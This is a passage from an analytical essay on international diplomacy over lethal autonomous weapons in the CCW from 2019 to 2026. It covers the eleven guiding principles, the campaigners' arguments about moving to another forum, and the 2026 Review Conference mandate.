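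More meeting days alone would not have produced a treaty, because the states that opposed one could have opposed it for four weeks as easily as for one. But the number of days did affect who could follow the talks. In 2019 the chair held informal sessions to make up for the short mandate, and France complained that these had no interpretation.

### The eleven guiding principles

The 2018 sessions produced a list of ten "possible guiding principles". In August 2019 the GGE removed the word "possible" and added an eleventh principle, and the annual meeting endorsed the whole list that November. The principles are not legally binding, because they are an annex to a meeting report (United Nations, 2019), which states adopt but do not sign or ratify as they would a treaty.

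According to a short preamble, international law and "relevant ethical perspectives" should guide the group's further work, and the principles do not prejudge the results of that work. The principles are lettered (a) to (k). Principle (a) is that international humanitarian law applies fully to all weapons systems, including autonomous ones. Principle (b) is that humans must keep responsibility for decisions to use weapons, because accountability cannot pass to a machine. States should consider this throughout a weapon's life cycle, from development to use.

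Principle (c), on human–machine interaction, was added in 2019. Under this principle, the interaction may take various forms and occur at various stages of a weapon's life, and it should ensure that any use of the weapon complies with the law. The amount and kind of interaction needed depend on factors such as the circumstances of the operation and what the weapon can do. The principle does not settle the argument over meaningful human control, because it would cover an operator who approves each target and might also cover an army that tests a system thoroughly and then lets it choose targets within set limits.

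The other eight cover a good deal of ground:

- States must ensure accountability for these weapons, including by operating them within a responsible chain of command (d).
- They must determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful, as existing law on weapons reviews requires (e).
- They should consider safeguards against hacking, proliferation and acquisition by terrorists (f), and carry out risk assessments (g).
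- They should also consider how the technology might help in upholding the law (h).
- Policymakers should not treat the technology as if it were human (i) or hamper its peaceful uses (j).
- The CCW is "an appropriate framework" for the subject, because it seeks a balance between military necessity and humanitarian concerns (k).

The most important omission is the term "human control". The GGE had used it in earlier reports, and most states still preferred it in 2019. Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin write that the United States insisted on removing it as a stand-alone phrase from the 2019 report, which Brazil, Costa Rica and others criticized. Acheson (2019), in *While a few countries control the CCW, we risk losing control over weapons*, says that France, Russia and the United Kingdom also objected to the term, especially in the new principle. France's objection was odd, since its armed forces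 minister had said that year that no machine should make life-or-death decisions outside "human control".

The report also omits human rights law and human dignity. Both were central to the clinic's case, and in 2014 Docherty had listed the frequent references to human rights law as one of her four promising signs.

Another cut removed a passage on how bias in the data used to program weapons could amplify prejudice based on gender and race, though the report still mentions such bias. According to Acheson, nobody had objected to the passage, and Ireland and South Africa got no real answer when they asked why it had been cut. The chair, Ljupčo Jivan Gjorgjinski of North Macedonia, included nearly the same words in the United Nations' *Chair’s summary of the discussion of the 2019 Group of Governmental Experts* (2019), which gives only his own view of the proceedings.

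### A result, or a substitute for one

France and Germany treated the principles as an achievement. In September 2019 their Alliance for Multilateralism, a diplomatic initiative to support international rules, issued a declaration with the eleven principles attached. Foreign ministers from dozens of countries endorsed it. The two governments had been calling for a non-binding political declaration that might lead to a code of conduct, and they saw the principles as a basis for one.

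The chair also thought the principles could be used, suggesting in his summary that the group might develop a "normative and operational framework" from them and that states could apply them domestically. The UN disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, welcomed them in October, though the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots also quotes her as saying that "more work remains to be done" to keep humans in control. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm that was not part of the campaign, considered their adoption progress.

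The campaign had rejected this approach before the list was final. In her March *Statement to the Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts*, Wareham (2019) said that guiding principles, declarations and codes of conduct were "not the answer" and spoke of a growing concern that military powers were using the talks to placate civil society. In her June *Statement to the CCW Consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, she called further principles "completely insufficient" and declined to comment on most of the draft. She feared that governments would use weak measures to justify continued investment in the weapons. As evidence she cited papers in which Russia, Australia and the United States had discussed how autonomous weapons could help them. The papers show that the three governments were interested in the weapons, but not that they needed the principles as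 an excuse.

The most detailed criticism of the text came from Article 36, a British organisation that helped found the campaign. In its *Critical Commentary on the “Guiding Principles”* (2019), Richard Moyes writes that principle (a) adds nothing, since no state in the talks had denied that humanitarian law applied. He thinks it does some harm by leaving out human rights law. He finds principle (c) useful only as "a placeholder for more substantial work elsewhere". He also suspects that the September declaration let France and Germany say they had kept a promise to work for a political declaration, although the text had not changed.

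Some of Moyes's points weaken the campaign's own arguments. He criticises non-governmental organisations for arguing that machines "will not be able to apply the rules on proportionality", because those rules bind people and not machines. Docherty had made a similar argument to theirs in 2014, when she doubted that robots could replicate the human judgement needed to comply with the rules. Moyes also sees principle (d) as a useful reply to the claim that autonomous weapons necessarily create an accountability gap, since any gap would come from how people manage the weapons. He accepts a narrower worry, that a commander might be formally accountable for a weapon with so much freedom of action that nobody could reasonably hold him responsible for what it did. This worry is close to the strongest part of the clinic's argument.

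Both camps regarded the principles as unfinished, and the September declaration itself called for their "further elaboration and expansion". They disagreed about what should follow. The annual meeting of November 2019 gave the campaign very little on this. States could not agree to begin work on a legal instrument, as Arms Control Today's *Decision on Autonomous Weapons Talks Eludes CCW* (2019) reported. They told the GGE to work on the "clarification, consideration and development" of aspects of a framework, and Russia resisted even the word "development" before giving way. Almost every state wanted 30 days of meetings over the next two years. Russia held out for 20, and the compromise was ten days in 2020 and between ten and 20 in 2021. Wareham had complained that August, in *Be bolder to prevent a future of killer robots* (2019), that the CCW was "still aiming too low and going too slow",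 much as Goose had feared in 2015.

Docherty viewed the principles a little more favorably once states had begun to use them. By September 2020 some governments had written commentaries on them for the GGE. In *Statement on Commonalities*, made for Human Rights Watch that month, Docherty said that nobody should see the principles as "an end in themselves", but that the exercise had led to more substantive discussions. By her estimate, at least three-quarters of states had focused on human control, the term that the United States had kept out of the report a year earlier. She urged states to negotiate a treaty on that basis.

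## Whether to stay in the convention or leave it

### What delegates agreed on in 2020

In August 2021, the clinic and Human Rights Watch published "Areas of Alignment", a paper based on five days of statements from the September 2020 session. They concluded that supporters of a treaty already agreed on much of what it should contain. They asked the Sixth Review Conference, due that December, for a mandate to negotiate. If the conference refused, they wanted states to take the treaty to another forum.

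Because of the pandemic, some delegates attended in Geneva and others online. Of the CCW's 125 states parties at the time, 56 took part and 46 spoke. At least 30 of the speakers, and the Arab Group as a bloc, used the term "human control", and at least 16 referred to "meaningful human control".

These counts are better evidence that the term had spread than that states wanted a treaty. India is one of the 16, and before the end of 2021 the clinic and Human Rights Watch were listing India, Russia and the United States as the main opponents of new law. The two organisations also wrote that a majority of CCW states parties agreed on the need for a treaty. Fewer than half of those states attended the session, so it could not establish this by itself, although the Arab Group and the Non-Aligned Movement spoke for some of the absent states.

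Russia stayed away and later insisted that the partly online meeting had "no official status". The dispute helped postpone that November's annual meeting, and states did not settle the dates for 2021 until April.

The clinic and Human Rights Watch compared what delegates had said with a treaty design they had prepared for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in 2019. Under this design:

- States would have a general duty to maintain meaningful human control over the use of force.
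- They would ban weapons that by their nature select and engage targets without such control, for example because machine learning makes their effects unpredictable.
- They would also ban weapons that use data such as weight, heat or sound to pick out people as targets.
- They would regulate all other weapons that choose targets by sensor, so that these too stayed under meaningful human control.

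The clinic had earlier asked for a single ban, but the new design makes some concessions to the critics. A rocket-defence system, one of their examples of a harmless use, could stay in service if its operators understood it, confined it and could switch it off.

The design is stricter in another respect, because the ban on targeting people would apply even to a machine that could perfectly distinguish a fighter from a civilian. The clinic objects that such a machine reduces a person to data. At least 13 states at the session had misgivings about machines attacking people, including France, which had rejected treaty negotiations two years earlier.

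"Areas of Alignment" is also more specific about control than the clinic's 2016 memorandum. Operators should understand how a weapon works and what it might treat as a target, know the surroundings in which it will operate, and be able to intervene after activating it. There should be limits on how long it operates, where, and against what kinds of target. Germany, France and at least six other states supported limits on time and area. The paper gives no figures for either, so a government could accept all of this and still defend a weapon that operated for a day over a large area.

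### "The CCW is not the right forum"

The clinic and Human Rights Watch published "Crunch Time on Killer Robots" shortly before the Review Conference of 13–17 December 2021. A CCW protocol was still their first request, but they no longer expected to get one. It would have taken three decisions, any of which opponents could block: the GGE recommending negotiations, the Review Conference adopting a mandate for them (with or without the recommendation), and states agreeing on a text.

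At the GGE's September session, at least 20 individual states and the Non-Aligned Movement had asked for new law. Some governments replied that the group had no authority to recommend negotiations. The clinic and Human Rights Watch answered by citing the 2019 mandate, which had told the group to work on the "development" of a framework, a word Russia had resisted at the time. Using a dictionary definition, they argued that development means creating something over a period of time and so would include negotiating a treaty. That is a fair reading of the word, but it could not help much in a forum where Russia was free to read it differently and withhold its consent.

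They also advised states not to settle for another round of discussions, or for a mandate to negotiate a political declaration or code of conduct. Portugal had suggested compiling the existing law in a non-binding document. Several opponents of a treaty took up the idea, but the Philippines called it a "distraction".

The conference did not agree to negotiate a treaty. In the interview Foote and Docherty published for the clinic the next month, Docherty said the outcome made clear that progress "cannot be made in a consensus body" and that the CCW "is not the right forum". She wanted some states to "step up and serve as champions" of negotiations elsewhere, and believed others would join them.

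The clinic developed this advice in "An Agenda for Action", a 40-page report from November 2022 that it also published with Human Rights Watch. Docherty was the lead author, and seven clinic students contributed. The report's main recommendation was to use another forum, which had been the fallback in 2021. The clinic announced the report just before the CCW's 2022 annual meeting and said there was no sign that states would agree to negotiate there "in 2023 or in the near future".

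The announcement's second reason for leaving is that India and Russia tried during 2022 to keep non-governmental organisations out of the discussions. Exclusion would be serious for a group that works by briefing delegates.

### The other places to negotiate

"An Agenda for Action" sets out two alternatives. States can start an independent process outside the United Nations, as they did for landmines and cluster munitions, or they can ask the UN General Assembly to open negotiations, as they did for nuclear weapons. The clinic and Human Rights Watch see the same advantages in both: participants who share a purpose, decisions by vote, firm deadlines, and openness to a wide range of states and organisations. "Crunch Time" describes the three precedents in detail.

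| Treaty | Where states negotiated it | How long it took | How they adopted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mine Ban Treaty (1997) | Independent process begun by Canada | Less than a year | Without a vote |
| Convention on Cluster Munitions (2008) | Independent process begun by Norway | 15 months | Without a vote, by 107 states |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017) | UN General Assembly | Seven months, after several years of preparation | 122 votes to 1, with one abstention |

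Canada invited states to Ottawa less than six months after a CCW Review Conference had failed to ban anti-personnel mines. Norway started its own process after the CCW had failed to deal adequately with cluster munitions. Both processes allowed a two-thirds majority to decide questions of substance, though neither used that rule. The clinic and Human Rights Watch think the rule mattered anyway, because a government that knows the others can outvote it has a reason to compromise. Governments that want less don't have that reason in the CCW, where they can't be outvoted.

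The one vote against the nuclear treaty came from the Netherlands. In the CCW it would have been enough to stop the treaty.

Nearly every state belongs to the General Assembly, so opponents would find a treaty negotiated there harder to dismiss than one from an independent process. But the Assembly is slower, and during the nuclear negotiations it kept non-governmental organisations out of the working groups that wrote the text. In the independent talks on landmines and cluster munitions, their role was almost equal to that of states. "Crunch Time" concludes that an independent process "may prove to be the most inclusive and efficient alternative". The clinic has an obvious interest in a forum that gives it almost the same role as a state, though campaigners did improve the earlier treaties. Survivors of cluster munitions, for instance, gave diplomats technical advice on key provisions.

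### Would the treaty bind anyone who matters?

The main argument for staying is that the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel all take part in the CCW talks, but none of them has joined any of the three treaties in the table. In 2022 the clinic and Human Rights Watch named ten states that were investing heavily in autonomous weapons: these five, Australia, Iran, South Korea, Turkey and the United Kingdom. If most of the ten stayed out of a new treaty, it would mainly bind governments that were not building the weapons.

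The clinic and Human Rights Watch reply that a treaty also changes how countries outside it behave. They point out in "Crunch Time" that the United States, which never joined the cluster munitions treaty, had launched only one cluster munition strike since states adopted it in 2008. That fits their account, but they do not show that the treaty was the reason. Later events also weaken the example, because a norm that had held for years weakened once governments thought they might need the weapon. In 2023 the United States began sending cluster munitions to Ukraine. Two years later Lithuania left the cluster munitions treaty, and it decided to leave the landmine treaty too, together with Estonia, Finland, Latvia and Poland, which also border Russia.

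The list of participants is better evidence for their case. More than half of the world's stockpilers of cluster munitions joined Norway's process, as did two-thirds of the countries that had used or produced them. Three of the seven states in its core group had stockpiles. So the process bound many of the states that had weapons to give up, even without the largest powers.

No such group exists yet for autonomous weapons. Seven states led the push for treaty negotiations in 2026: Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. None is among the ten big investors on the clinic's list. If these seven led an independent process, they would start with less leverage than Norway had and would need to recruit a few states that are developing the weapons.

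The advantage of staying in the convention is easy to overstate. The big military powers have taken part in the discussions since 2014, and several have used their place there to prevent negotiations. Even if they allowed a protocol to be adopted, each state would still choose whether to join it. Meanwhile, as Docherty said in 2022, the longer the issue remains stalled, "the more time developers of autonomous weapons systems have to hone new technologies".

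The two sides disagree about whether a rule can restrain a government that has not accepted it. The record on cluster munitions suggests that it can for a while, when the government does not badly need the weapon. If autonomous weapons prove as useful as their developers hope, the case for staying would be stronger, provided that the CCW can produce a rule at all.

### Back to the rolling text, 2025 and 2026

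Most treaty supporters kept working in the CCW on the chair's rolling text, and the champions Docherty had asked for did not open negotiations elsewhere. In September 2025 Brazil told the GGE, on behalf of 42 countries, that the draft was already a "sufficient basis for negotiations" and that they were ready to begin "within the CCW". By 4 September 2026 Automated Decision Research, which monitors the issue for the campaign, counted more than 70 states supporting negotiations on the basis of this work.

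When the GGE finished its last session before the Review Conference, Human Rights Watch wrote in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the group's final report did not fully reflect the progress states had made, but was "a sufficient foundation for launching negotiations". On 12 November, in *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), Human Rights Watch warned that failure to act at the conference would leave civilians "dangerously exposed" to new military technology.

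These hopes for the CCW contrast with the 2022 advice to leave it. But advocates cannot move a negotiation to another forum by themselves, and in 2026 the governments they needed were in Geneva. "Crunch Time" had already described the CCW as an "incubator", and a set of elements that delegates had worked through line by line would presumably be useful to anyone who later negotiated elsewhere, though less so if delegates had weakened the text to reach agreement.

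### The Seventh Review Conference, November 2026

Before the conference, delegates had two proposed timetables for a treaty. The group of seven wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the committee responsible for the mandate, proposed 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028, with a draft protocol by the end. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, reports that Schialer and the conference's Swiss president, Ambassador Julien Thöni, discussed the mandate privately with diplomats from 28 October. The next day, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution that Løvold cites as evidence of broad support for controls on AI weapons.

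Once the conference had begun, the United States proposed five years of talks on non-binding guidelines, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026). The Red Cross had called for binding rules within one year, and on 18 November it again urged states to "act now" in *Autonomous weapons* (2026). By the middle of the week, the Stop Killer Robots campaign had counted 98 states in favour of a treaty, as reported in its *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Two-thirds of the CCW's 128 parties is 86, so the supporters would probably have won a vote under the rules Canada and Norway used, even if a few of the 98 were not parties.

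After negotiating all night, the conference decided without a vote, shortly before five on the Saturday morning, to ask states "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons systems. The work is to take two years, until 2028, and the instrument may or may not be legally binding. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's coverage, attributes the failure to get a treaty mandate to Russian objections.

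The Swiss foreign ministry called the same decision a significant step forward for humanitarian disarmament and said it proved that progress was still possible despite geopolitical tensions, according to Corriere del Ticino's *Conferenza sui robot killer, per il DFAE è «Un passo avanti significativo»* (2026). Switzerland was partly judging its own work, since Thöni had presided and had helped Schialer find the compromise. The ministry also acknowledged that a majority of states had wanted a mandate for a binding instrument, that the consensus rule had made this impossible, and that negotiators would settle the legal form only at the end. The UN disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the decision a "significant achievement" but allowed that the glass might be half empty, ABC News reported.

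Campaigners mostly criticised the agreement. Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate", and the Red Cross regretted the decision and repeated its appeal for a treaty. Human Rights Watch found the result "disappointing", according to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026), but it was not speaking for the clinic.

The wording goes further than the previous mandate, in which states asked the GGE only for elements of an instrument. They have now asked for the instrument itself. Thöni said the next task was to work out which weapons international humanitarian law could prohibit and which ones states should regulate instead. The clinic had promoted roughly this two-part structure since 2019, though the Red Cross and several governments had also proposed it.

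The new mandate, however, is no stronger than the old one on legal form. "Crunch Time" had warned against a mandate to negotiate something less than a treaty, and this one permits that. So far, it also bears out Docherty's judgement of January 2022. Nearly five years later, with far more governments asking for a treaty, the CCW's members still could not agree to negotiate one. The governments that opposed binding rules in 2026 will be able to refuse them again in 2028.
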